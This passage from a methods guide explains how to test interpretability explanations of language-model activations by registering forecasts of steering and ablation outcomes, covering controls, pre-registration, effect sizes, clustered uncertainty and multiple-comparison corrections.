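Statisticians call this quantity an interaction. It excludes any advantage that the explanation has in both rows or that the direction has in both columns. However, it combines the benefit of the right explanation with the harm done by a shuffled one. If shuffled explanations mislead forecasters more about the true direction than about random pushes, the interaction will be larger than the benefit alone. The no-explanation condition is worth adding as a third column because it separates the two effects.

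The rows also need similar mixes of outcomes. If most random pushes leave the output unchanged, forecasters could do well in the bottom row by always answering "no change". Matching on KL divergence helps, but equal KL can still mean one clear change in one row and many tiny changes in the other. The experimenter can select items so that each outcome is about as common in one row as in the other, or measure skill relative to each row's base rates.

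### Text inversion

A verbalizer or an activation oracle could produce helpful text without revealing anything about the model's later computation. It might recover the prompt from the activation and comment on it, as any reader could. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion and consider it a major obstacle to evaluating oracles.

The two-by-two design can sometimes expose it. Suppose forecasters can't see the prompt, but the oracle's answers reveal its topic. Knowing the topic would help them predict the output after any push, including a random one. In another invented example, the top row is again 62% and 45%, but the bottom row is 57% and 40%. The interaction is then $(62-45)-(57-40) = 0$, although the true explanation raises accuracy by 17 points in each row.

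The more direct solution is to let every forecaster read the prompt. If forecasters who read only the prompt do as well as those who read only the oracle's answer, the answer may contain nothing beyond what was in the prompt. Forecasters should see the text only up to the token under study, because later text can't affect the activation.

This comparison is still not quite fair if the oracle reasons better about the text than the forecaster does. A further control is to give a language model of the same size the text instead of the activations and ask it the same question as the oracle. Bauer and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, asking why it was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than Qwen3-8B's score from the full text. This is some evidence that the oracle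 does more than text inversion, but a stronger model reading the text might have scored as well. Bauer and colleagues also say that in many settings, people can get the same insight by reading the model's written reasoning.

Another approach is to choose questions that the text doesn't answer. For their training data, Bauer and colleagues had a language model split a chain of reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer by reading the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. A forecast test could similarly discard every outcome that a prompt-only forecaster predicts confidently and correctly. The remaining items are harder than average, so the resulting accuracy applies only to items like them.

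### Forecasts that use no language

Even if an explanation helps a forecaster, a simple calculation might predict the intervention's outcome better. Two methods from 2026 predict side effects of steering without any explanation.

In August, Ong and colleagues asked whether steering towards one behaviour would raise or lower another. Their forecast is

$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\; r_j \rangle$$

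where $v_i$ is the steering direction for behaviour $i$. The matrix $W$ predicts activations four to five layers later from activations at the steered layer, so $Wv_i$ estimates what the push has become by then. The vector $r_j$ is a linear probe that predicts the judge's score for behaviour $j$ from those later activations. The angle brackets stand for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. A positive result means that behaviour $j$ should increase. The researchers fitted $W$ and $r_j$ to between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered outputs per model, while measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered ones.

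Here is an invented example with two numbers per activation. Let

$$v_i = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad W = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad r_j = \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Since $Wv_i = (0.5,\ 0.8)$, the forecast is $0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.8 \times 1 = -0.7$, a decrease in behaviour $j$. Comparing the push with the probe directly gives $\langle v_i, r_j\rangle = 0.2$, which suggests an increase. The direct comparison misses the effect of the layers in between, which turn part of the push into a component that reduces behaviour $j$.

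Unlike cosine similarity, which is the same in both directions, the formula can also predict opposite signs for the effect of $i$ on $j$ and the effect of $j$ on $i$. The measured effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs with significant effects both ways. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

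Among the 10% of side effects that the formula predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common sign was right in 50% to 58%. But plain cosine similarity was right in 66% to 75% of its own top 10%, and its difference from the formula was not statistically significant in any model.

The formula did better at ordering side effects from the largest increase to the largest decrease. For steering directions whose effects were not used to fit it, its average rank correlation with the measured order was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. These figures cover only behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. On all 67 behaviours, the formula's correlation fell to 0.22 to 0.30. Ong and colleagues also used measured side effects of other behaviours to tune one setting of $W$, so the method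 did not rely entirely on unsteered data.

Experimenters who have already run many interventions can use even simpler baselines. Copying the measured side effects of the most similar known direction gave a rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.52. Listing the behaviours that usually change most, regardless of the steering direction, identified the largest changes better than the formula did.

In June, Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, instead predicted how cleanly a feature would steer. This covers stability, which is how similarly steering the feature changes the output in different contexts, and collateral spread, which is how many features in a later layer also change. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan calculated statistics that require no steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours', how often it fires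 together with other features, and how strongly it affects token scores directly. Duan then fitted a regression relating these statistics to the side effects of some steered features and used it to predict the side effects of the rest.

| Model | Rank correlation for stability | Rank correlation for collateral spread |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.40 | 0.38 |
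| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Duan then used the predictions to choose features and steered them in new contexts. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean were more stable than those predicted to be messy and had less collateral spread for the size of their effect. In Pythia, the only difference was that they were more stable. In Llama and Gemma, the only difference was that they had less collateral spread, and this difference was small in Gemma. The most useful statistic also varied by model, so a regression fitted to one model may not work on another.

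Comparing an explanation with these methods requires the forecaster and the formula to predict the same outcome on the same items, such as whether steering a feature will make replies more or less thorough. In a further condition, the forecaster sees the formula's prediction with and without the explanation, which shows whether the explanation adds anything to that prediction. Explanations that only name a concept may add little. When Ong and colleagues predicted side effects by comparing only the written definitions of the behaviours, the rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.10.

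## Registering the forecasts in advance

A study can make every forecast blind and still mislead its readers. Suppose that an experimenter tests a useless explanation at four layers and five steering strengths, and that it has a 5% chance of passing in each of these 20 settings. If the settings are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

Even if an experimenter writes 20 forecasts before seeing any results, a reader who sees only the successful one can't tell that there were 19 others.

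Pre-registration is meant to prevent this. Researchers file their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform that records the date, then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any divergence in the final paper (*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, 2023). AI research venues do not require pre-registration, according to *Reproducibility* (2025).

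### What registration protects against

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) uses a simulation to show how much ordinary choices of method can affect a result. It tested whether language models show anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls later estimates towards it. Nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers gave 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the estimates moved away from the anchor, were unaffected by it, or moved towards it more strongly than people's usually do. A researcher could have reported any of these conclusions with a sensible-looking method. A test of a decoded explanation also involves choosing a layer, token, strength and judge.

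If the plan states what a vague label such as "formal language" means, registration also stops researchers from reinterpreting the label to fit the result.

A forecast sheet, like the one for the rabbit case, records one prediction before one intervention. A registration covers the whole study. It specifies which explanations get a forecast, which results count and how the researchers will draw a conclusion from those results, and it commits them to reporting every one. The registration can come before the forecasts. If a simulator generates the forecasts, the experimenter can register its prompt and version, then collect and store its forecasts before running the interventions.

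In studies with human participants, the data don't exist until people take part. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that a released language model is always available, so a researcher can run and revise an analysis many times before registering it. When registering forecasts, the researcher can at most promise that nobody has yet run the listed interventions on the listed prompts.

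### What to fix

Vaccaro and Thomas and colleagues both provide templates for experiments with language models. The table adapts their advice to tests of decoded explanations.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Explanation text | The exact wording and the intended reading of any vague phrase. If the text doesn't exist yet, the verbalizer's version, its sampling settings, the number of samples and the rule for choosing among them. |
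| Exclusions | Which features, prompts and answers to drop. For example, retry an unreadable simulator answer once, then drop the item. |
| Data split | Which features and prompts are for exploration and which are for the test. |
| Intervention | Layer, token, direction and strength, or the rule that sets the strength. |
| Simulator or judge | The full prompt, exact model version and sampling settings, and what to do about refusals and disagreements. |
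| Controls | Their type and number, how they match the real intervention, and the random seeds. |
| Main outcome | The one score that decides the result. |
| Pass mark | The value that counts as a pass and, if there is such a category, a near miss. |
| Analysis | The formula or code, what counts as one independent item, and any correction for many tests. |
| Failed interventions | The checks that each intervention must pass, and the verdict if it doesn't. |
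| Earlier attempts | Every prompt, layer, strength and judge that the researchers have already tried. |

Prompts need to be registered verbatim because small changes in wording or format can change a model's answers. Vaccaro also recommends recording the date of access for a judge that runs on a company's servers, since the company may update the model without changing its name.

Researchers can easily leave earlier attempts out of a registration. Trying 15 simulator prompts before registering one is often a legitimate part of the design, but readers should know about the other 14 because the chosen prompt may be the one that made the explanations look best.

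A plan can leave some choices open if it includes a rule for making them, such as "If fewer than 80% of pilot outputs are coherent at 0.5 nats, use 0.25 nats." The plan can also fix the conclusions in advance. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the researchers wrote down before each run what they would conclude from a null or unfavourable result. They would have preferred to avoid two of the conclusions they reached this way.

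### Proof of date

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | An outside organisation received this plan on this date. | The researchers may already have run the interventions, or registered several plans and cited only one. |
| Commit in a version-control system such as Git | These files existed together, and later commits show how they changed. | The researcher's computer supplies the date, and the researcher can rewrite the history. A copy on a public server makes both harder to hide. |
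| File hash | The file is the same one from which someone calculated the hash. | A hash has no date of its own. If it never left the researcher's computer, they can edit the file and calculate a new one. |

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different code. Publishing the hash therefore commits a researcher to a file without revealing it, which is useful when judges must not see the forecasts. The researcher should also state the number of forecast files, because otherwise they could publish 20 hashes and later reveal only the file with the best forecasts.

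In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) used a file timestamp and a hash to register a prediction in advance, and describes them as local records, not a third-party registry. The prediction was that groups of 32 language-model agents could not settle on a wrong answer if each agent read, on average, fewer than 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. It failed, which makes the weak record easier to trust, since anyone who rewrote the record afterwards would probably have made the prediction match the results. A successful forecast needs better proof, and a sensible combination is a public registry for the plan, a public commit for the code and prompts, and a published hash for the sealed forecasts.

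### Three registered studies

Three studies from 2026 registered predictions about interventions, but none of them tested decoded explanations. The researchers based their predictions on their own analyses and expectations rather than on sentences describing activations. The studies are still useful as examples of how to register and score such predictions.

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) studies 4×4 determinants and integrations by parts in which a model gets one plus or minus sign wrong and everything else right. The researchers used 1,000 cases to choose layers and set pass marks, and reserved another 2,253 for the test. Before testing each model, they committed the plan, the chosen layers and the reserved cases to Git. At that point, they had not yet measured anything inside the model on the reserved cases.

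They registered six predictions for each of five models, with details that varied by model. The predictions covered how late the model settles on a sign, which layers push towards it, and what happens when someone removes or adds the direction for "minus". The last two columns of the table below show the prediction for how often steering at the highest strength changes the sign in determinant errors.

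| Model | Confirmed | Near miss | Miss | Registered rate of changed signs | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1 | 4 | 0 | At least 5% | 27.3% (18 of 66) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5 | 1 | 0 | At least 20% | 57.5% (46 of 80) |
| Phi-4-14B | 6 | 0 | 0 | At most 10% | 4.1% (6 of 145) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 | 0 | 0 | No minimum | 43.6% (71 of 163) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 5 | 0 | 1 | No minimum | 24.0% (6 of 25) |

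Of the 29 predictions that received a verdict, 23 passed. A thirtieth had no verdict because the researchers withdrew its pass mark before measuring anything. The 29 include the steering prediction for Llama, which the researchers added later and labelled exploratory. Without it, 22 of 28 passed.

These totals are hard to interpret as a success rate because some pass marks were more demanding than others and the scoring rules differed between models. Phi missed one of its two marks for late decisions (92.2% against 95%), but the prediction still counted as confirmed because Phi's plan pooled the two tasks. Mistral missed one of its two marks (55.7% against 60%), which counted as a near miss.

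Phi's result is the most informative because the researchers had predicted that steering would fail. Steering lowered the written sign's lead over the other sign by 8.0 logits on average, but the lead was usually too large for this to change the sign. Without that measurement, a bug in the steering code could also have explained the failure.

The Gemma case shows why the record should be public. According to the scorecard, the researchers fixed layers 55 and 58 in the plan, kept them when later data favoured 58 and 60, and accepted four near misses. But the paper's description of the steering experiment gives 58 and 60 as the fixed layers. The dated files are the best way to find out which layers the plan named.

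A function vector is a direction that makes a model perform a task, such as putting a verb in the past tense, without any examples in the prompt. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) registered an expected range of steering accuracy for each of 12 tasks before testing six models. The table shows half of the tasks.

| Task | Registered range | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 0.35–0.55 | 0.82–0.98 |
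| Plural | 0.30–0.50 | 0.85–1.00 |
| Name the broader category | 0.25–0.45 | 0.09–0.90 |
| Capitalise a word | 0.00–0.05 | 0.03–0.87 |
| Give the first letter | 0.05–0.20 | 0.36–0.78 |
| Reverse a word | 0.00–0.08 | 0.03–0.39 |

Nadaf describes the last three tasks as negative controls, on which steering was expected to fail, and reports that two of the three predictions were wrong. By the registered ranges, all three were wrong for at least one model. Nadaf writes that reversing a word behaved as predicted, although its accuracy reached 0.39, above the registered upper limit of 0.08. Readers can notice this because the forecast was a numerical range. If it had been "steering will mostly fail", they could have argued over whether the result contradicted it.

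Nadaf's ranges had two weaknesses that forecasts about explanations should avoid. Nadaf used the same range for all six models, and on the broader-category task some results fell below it and others above. Nadaf also reported the best accuracy across all layers and at least eight strengths, which tends to raise the reported accuracy. Researchers who register a range should state whether it applies to the best setting or to one chosen beforehand.

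In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) predicted which grammatical rules small language models would keep or lose during training. Their interventions changed the training text, not the activations. Of 42 registered predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 were "unscoreable" because the measurement didn't meet its own requirements or the edit damaged unrelated abilities.

Li and Sreedhar applied this rule in one case where they edited the training text to weaken the pattern that "she" follows a girl's name. At a medium dose, all three models lost the pattern, as predicted, but two also got worse at unrelated tasks. Li and Sreedhar therefore recorded the prediction as unscoreable rather than as a success.

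In tests of explanations, "unscoreable" corresponds to the inconclusive verdict for interventions that fail their checks. The experimenter should apply the checks to every item before looking at the forecasts, to avoid discarding failed predictions as "unscoreable". The experimenter should also report the pass rate both for scoreable predictions (here 65%) and for all predictions (here 52%).

### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

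To prevent undisclosed trial runs, Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers develop their analysis on current models, register it with a rule for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. The rule has to be precise enough for an outsider to decide whether a new model qualifies. It should also include conditions for abandoning a model and moving on to the next, such as too many unreadable answers.

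The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. Those reviews predate widely available public language models, so the researchers treated every "AI" verdict as false. They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and looked for combinations that produced a false finding. On the next model released, the false finding disappeared in 73.9% of cases for the peer reviews and 72.7% for the other task, which compared food diaries, so about a quarter remained. In a smaller test that they registered in March 2026, six of seven false findings disappeared on the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20.

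An explanation of one model's activation can't be transferred directly to the next model. A verbalizer works on activations from the model it was trained for, and latent 4,112 in one sparse autoencoder need not match latent 4,112 in another. Researchers can instead register a procedure that specifies how to train a verbalizer for the new model, which relative depth to use, how to sample texts and derive forecasts, and how to set the intervention strength. This would test the method of producing explanations but not any existing explanation. It would also require access to the new model's activations and enough computing power to train a new verbalizer.

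A general claim, such as "models plan their rhymes at the line break", can carry over to a new model, but if it fails there, that would not refute it for the old one. Ma and Rui's patches at the line break often changed the rhyme in Gemma-3-27B but almost never in Qwen3-32B.

For explanations of an existing model, testing on new prompts is more practical than testing on an unreleased model. The experimenter could register the plan, then take prompts from text published later or select them with a public lottery draw. Nobody could have tried the interventions on those prompts before registration. The researchers could still have tuned their method to the existing model in general, which a test on an unreleased model would rule out.

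### Exploration, sloppy plans and deviations

Researchers often object that registration restricts exploration. One participant interviewed for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) worried that it would limit creativity. The concern is reasonable for decoded explanations, because nobody may know at the start which layer or strength will work. Splitting the explanations into an exploratory set and a held-out set solves most of the problem. With 200 labelled features, for instance, researchers could use 60 to try out layers, strengths, prompts and judges freely, then register one procedure and run it once on the other 140. Unexpected results from the 140 are still worth publishing as exploratory findings, and a new registration can test them on new features.

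The split should keep related items together. Two tokens from the same prompt share most of their context, so if one is in the exploratory set, the other is not a fresh test. Nadaf faced a similar problem when training probes, because each word appeared in eight templates, and kept all eight on the same side of the split.

Another objection is that experiments on language models are so cheap that anyone who doubts a result can rerun it. Vaccaro replies that rerunning the published setup doesn't reveal the versions that the researchers abandoned.

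A registration can also be sloppy. The participant who worried about creativity seemed ready to go back to the test data if the analysis continued, which would have defeated the purpose of registering. A useful check is to have two people outside the project apply the plan to invented results and see whether they reach the same verdict. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, software linked each registered rule to the verdict in the results and flagged any registered method or limitation that the paper left out. Reviewers can also assess the plan before the experiment begins, and *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* assumes that they will.

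Researchers can run everything first and register the best-performing version afterwards, and this is the hardest objection to answer. A public date doesn't rule it out, and researchers can recreate a local record from scratch. Held-back material gives better protection, especially if someone else controls it. An independent group could choose the test prompts after registration or run the interventions itself. Li and Sreedhar reserved three random seeds for a later replication and report that they have never evaluated any model trained with them. That would be stronger evidence if another group held the models.

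Most studies will depart from their plan somewhere. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, tested the prompts, token limits and answer-reading software around language models. They registered their fourth study publicly on the Open Science Framework, but failed to commit a set of file hashes before the first replication run. They reported the deviation and treated all of that study's results as descriptive. This is strict, but because they reported the deviation, readers can decide how much it matters.

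For each deviation, researchers should give the date, the reason, the results they had already seen and, where possible, the score under the original plan. A change made before anyone has seen the relevant results does much less harm than one made afterwards. Li and Sreedhar first tried to restore a lost rule by adding supporting sentences throughout training, but this failed, possibly because many of the sentences came too late. After seeing this result, they registered a dated amendment and then ran a new test with all the sentences early in training, which also failed to restore the rule.

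## Effect sizes, sample size and many comparisons

A registered plan specifies which score decides the result. The experimenter still has to report how large the effect is, how uncertain it is, and how many other results they could have reported.

### Two effects to measure

A forecast test has two effect sizes. The intervention effect is how much the intervention changed the output, and the explanation effect is how much the explanation improved the forecast. For one explanation tested on $n$ prompts, they are

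$$\text{Intervention effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[P_j(\text{outcome, with intervention}) - P_j(\text{outcome, without})\big]$$

$$\text{Explanation effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[L_j(\text{no explanation}) - L_j(\text{explanation})\big]$$

Here the outcome is the one named in the forecast, and $L_j$ is the forecaster's error on prompt $j$, such as the squared error used in the Brier score.

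The intervention's effect on answers can be large while the explanation's effect on forecast accuracy is close to zero, or the reverse. If an ablation changes almost every answer, forecasters may expect this without any explanation. An explanation can also improve forecasts when the intervention doesn't change the answer, by correctly implying that the feature plays no part in it.

*Predictive Credit* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the explanation effect for forecasts of machine-learning experiments rather than of changes to activations. A language model predicted how a planned change would affect a classifier from a description alone, from the description plus a research agent's explanation of why the change should work, and from the description plus an explanation borrowed from a closely matched experiment. On a set of toxicity tests, the agent's explanations reduced the gap between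 two forecasts of the same experiment by 64.5%. The average error was 0.02056 with the description alone, 0.02041 with the agent's explanations and 0.02023 with the borrowed ones. The agent's explanations made the forecasts more consistent but not detectably more accurate, so agreement between forecasts can't be used to measure the explanation effect.

Their main score for these tests, which rates forecast ranges, was 0.0026 worse with the explanations (95% interval from 0.0174 worse to 0.0104 better). This is compatible with a small benefit, no effect or some harm. An experimenter can conclude that an explanation adds nothing of practical value only if the interval lies entirely inside a margin fixed beforehand.

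### Raw units before standardised ones

Percentage points are easier to picture than a standardised score. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that letting Qwen3-8B reason before answering made it 28.2 percentage points less likely to take "some" to mean "not all" (95% interval 16.7 to 41.0). Intervention effects on token scores can be given in nats or logits, and explanation effects in Brier score units.

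Cohen's $d$, the usual standardised effect, divides an average difference by a standard deviation, so it can rank two effects in the opposite order from their average sizes. In an invented example, one intervention raises a word's probability by about 2 points on every prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so $d$ is 4. Another raises it by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 40, so $d$ is only 0.5. The second effect is ten times as large but has a smaller $d$ because it varies much more across prompts. Studies also differ in what they divide by. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* warns that its standardised effect, which compares a direction with random ones, is not a Cohen effect size.

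A test statistic does not measure effect size either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ablated sparse autoencoder features in two Pythia models. It counted a feature's label as supported if the ablation harmed predictions of the labelled token more than other predictions, by at least 1.96 standard errors. Of the labelled features, 45% passed, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The difference is convincing, but standard errors shrink as the amount of text grows, so with enough text even a negligible effect would pass. The change in prediction error measures the size of the effect, so it should be reported with the pass rate.

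A positive control helps readers judge whether a reliable effect is also large. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) rewrote consumer complaints in different styles and asked AI systems what remedy each complaint deserved. Some styles reliably did better, but on new complaints every gap in the rate of monetary remedies was within 0.5 percentage points. Changing relevant facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect. In a test of explanations, the whole-activation patch can serve as a similar positive control for judging the size of the intervention effect.

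### What counts as one observation

Suppose that an experimenter tests 200 explanations on 30 prompts each, which makes 6,000 trials. A good label will succeed on most of its prompts and a bad one will fail on most, so trials of the same explanation resemble each other. If the correlation between them is $\rho = 0.2$ and each explanation has $m = 30$ trials, the design effect is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 29 \times 0.2 = 6.8$$

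*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses this formula for families of similar prompts. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size, here $6{,}000 / 6.8 \approx 880$. At 50% accuracy, the 95% interval is about ±3.3 percentage points, compared with ±1.3 points for 6,000 independent trials.

Adding more prompts per explanation soon stops helping. Doubling the prompts to 60 per explanation raises the effective sample size only to about 940, and no number of prompts can raise it above $200 / 0.2 = 1{,}000$. Doubling the number of explanations instead would raise it to about 1,760.

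Corrections of this size occur in practice. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), 120 prompts with 20 answers each gave 2,400 answers, but answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the full set was equivalent to only 407 independent answers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error on the DROP reading test.

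The right unit depends on the claim. For a claim about one explanation, it is the prompt. For a claim about a labelling method, it is the explanation, and a small number of features leaves a wide interval however many prompts each one has. If 20 of 40 features pass, the 95% interval is approximately

$$50\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{40}} = 50\% \pm 15 \text{ percentage points}$$

Halving the width of the interval takes 160 features. A claim about models or layers in general also needs several models or layers. The 45% rate in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* comes from 405 features. If those features were independent, the interval would be about 5 points either way, but the reported interval runs from 29% to 58%. The wider interval seems reasonable, since the rate varied from 24% to 58% across the four combinations of model and layer.

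Repeated answers from the same simulator or judge add especially little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. If the individual verdicts are lost and only their total remains, it is safer to use the number of prompts as the sample size. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) did this for 670 generated texts, calculating the interval as if there were 52 observations, one for each prompt.

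According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), disagreement between judges also adds an error that adding items cannot reduce. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors were 53 to 70% too small when they ignored the choice of judge and the wording of its prompt. More data made the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrowed around an answer that was partly specific to one judge. Experimenters should therefore score at least a subset of the outputs with several judges and prompts.

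### The cluster bootstrap and paired comparisons

The cluster bootstrap calculates an interval without requiring an estimate of $\rho$. For the 200 explanations, it works as follows:

1. On each trial, subtract the forecaster's error with the explanation from the error without it.
2. Draw 200 explanations at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep all 30 trials of each one drawn.
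3. Average the differences in this new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the interval.

Resampling individual trials instead would again treat them as independent. In *Who Gets Named*, that mistake made the intervals about a third too narrow. A more cautious version, the hierarchical bootstrap, also resamples the prompts within each explanation drawn (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). If all 200 explanations share the same 30 prompts, the experimenter should resample the prompts as a second set of clusters, because one odd prompt would affect every explanation.

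The bootstrap can be unreliable with few clusters. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 items, and for one rare outcome a standard formula gave a p-value of 0.025 while the bootstrap gave 0.18. The study kept the formula's p-value as its main result on the grounds that a few unstable resamples had inflated the bootstrap's. That may be right, but researchers should specify the method in their plan, before they know which one gives the smaller p-value.

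Step 1 makes the comparison paired. Some items are hard with or without an explanation, and subtracting the two errors removes much of this shared difficulty. Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. In an invented case, the average Brier scores with and without explanations each have a standard error of 0.015, and $r$ is 0.75. Treating them as separate samples gives a standard error of 0.021 for the difference, whereas pairing gives 0.011. When there are more than two conditions, every resample should use the same explanations for all of them, as *MisleadQA* (2026) does for its models and conditions, so that each comparison stays paired.

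The same numbers show how many explanations a study needs. With 200 explanations, a paired standard error of 0.011 means that the benefit varies between explanations with a standard deviation of about 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 0.03 in the Brier score at the 5% level, the experimenter needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.15^2}{0.03^2} \approx 196 \text{ explanations}$$

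With only 40 explanations, the smallest improvement the study could detect with the same reliability would be about 0.066. A null result would then be only weak evidence against an improvement of 0.03.

When the outcome is a single token, using its probability instead of sampled answers removes one source of noise. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under study.

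### Testing 200 explanations at once

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. It reports that interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Testing many explanations can easily produce such results. If 200 explanations are all useless and each has a 5% chance of passing the test, about 10 will pass.

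To test whether a labelling method improves forecasts on average, an experimenter can run one test on the average of all 200 explanations, without correcting for multiple comparisons. The correction is necessary if the experimenter wants to identify which explanations passed.

There are three common corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 200 explanations needs a p-value of at most $0.05/200 = 0.00025$. Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them with $0.05/200$, $0.05/199$, $0.05/198$ and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Benjamini–Hochberg also sorts them, but looks for the largest rank $k$ at which

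$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{200} \times 0.05$$

and passes every explanation up to that rank. With five invented p-values, the thresholds are:

| p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010, pass | 0.010, pass | 0.010, pass |
| 0.011 | 0.010, fail | 0.0125, pass | 0.020, pass |
| 0.020 | 0.010, fail | 0.0167, fail | 0.030, pass |
| 0.045 | 0.010, fail | Already stopped | 0.040, fail |
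| 0.200 | 0.010, fail | Already stopped | 0.050, fail |

Without any correction, four of the five would pass.

Bonferroni and Holm both limit the chance of even one false pass to 5%. Holm never passes fewer explanations than Bonferroni, so Bonferroni's main advantage is simplicity. Benjamini–Hochberg limits the average share of false passes among all passes, and its usual guarantee requires tests that are independent or positively related. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for promising labels that someone will check again. Holm is safer if people will rely on each explanation that passes, for instance in a safety audit.

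A correction for multiple comparisons covers only the claim that was tested. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a related method with a 10% limit on false discoveries and selected 129 of 512 latents as relevant to sentiment. That limit applies to the latents' association with sentiment, not to the effects of steering them. Guo and colleagues found large gaps between association and steering effects, even though they had chosen their latents with Benjamini–Hochberg.

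The plan also has to specify which tests are corrected together. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* steered at six strengths and applied Holm's method separately within each. At one of the weaker strengths, the 95% intervals excluded zero for both steering directions, but both corrected p-values were 0.0549, so neither effect was significant after correction. The paper treats the results across all six strengths as descriptive, which is appropriate because correcting within each strength does not account for having tried six. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for every comparison it runs, including those the user might not report.

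### How many random directions a test needs

The ranking test that Laubrock used works with any number $m$ of random directions. If $b$ of them move the forecast outcome at least as much as the real direction does, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The added ones count the real direction as part of the group. Without them, the p-value would be zero whenever the real direction ranked first. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) explains that a zero makes no sense for a random sample of controls, and is especially dangerous before a correction for many tests because it passes any threshold. The formula is exact only if, under the null hypothesis, the real direction is equally likely to have any rank. A low p-value therefore means the direction is unusual among controls of the kind used.

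With Laubrock's 100 controls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/101 \approx 0.0099$, far above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00025, so none of the 200 explanations could pass, however strong its effect. Holm's procedure starts at the same threshold, so it would pass none either. Reaching that threshold requires at least 3,999 control directions, because $1/(3{,}999 + 1) = 0.00025$.

Benjamini–Hochberg can pass explanations at the floor if there are enough of them. With $k$ explanations at the floor, the condition is $0.0099 \le 0.00025\,k$, which first holds at $k = 40$. If 40 explanations beat all 100 of their controls, all 40 pass, but 39 would not be enough on their own. Only about two of 200 useless explanations would reach the floor by chance, so this sharp jump comes from having too few controls.

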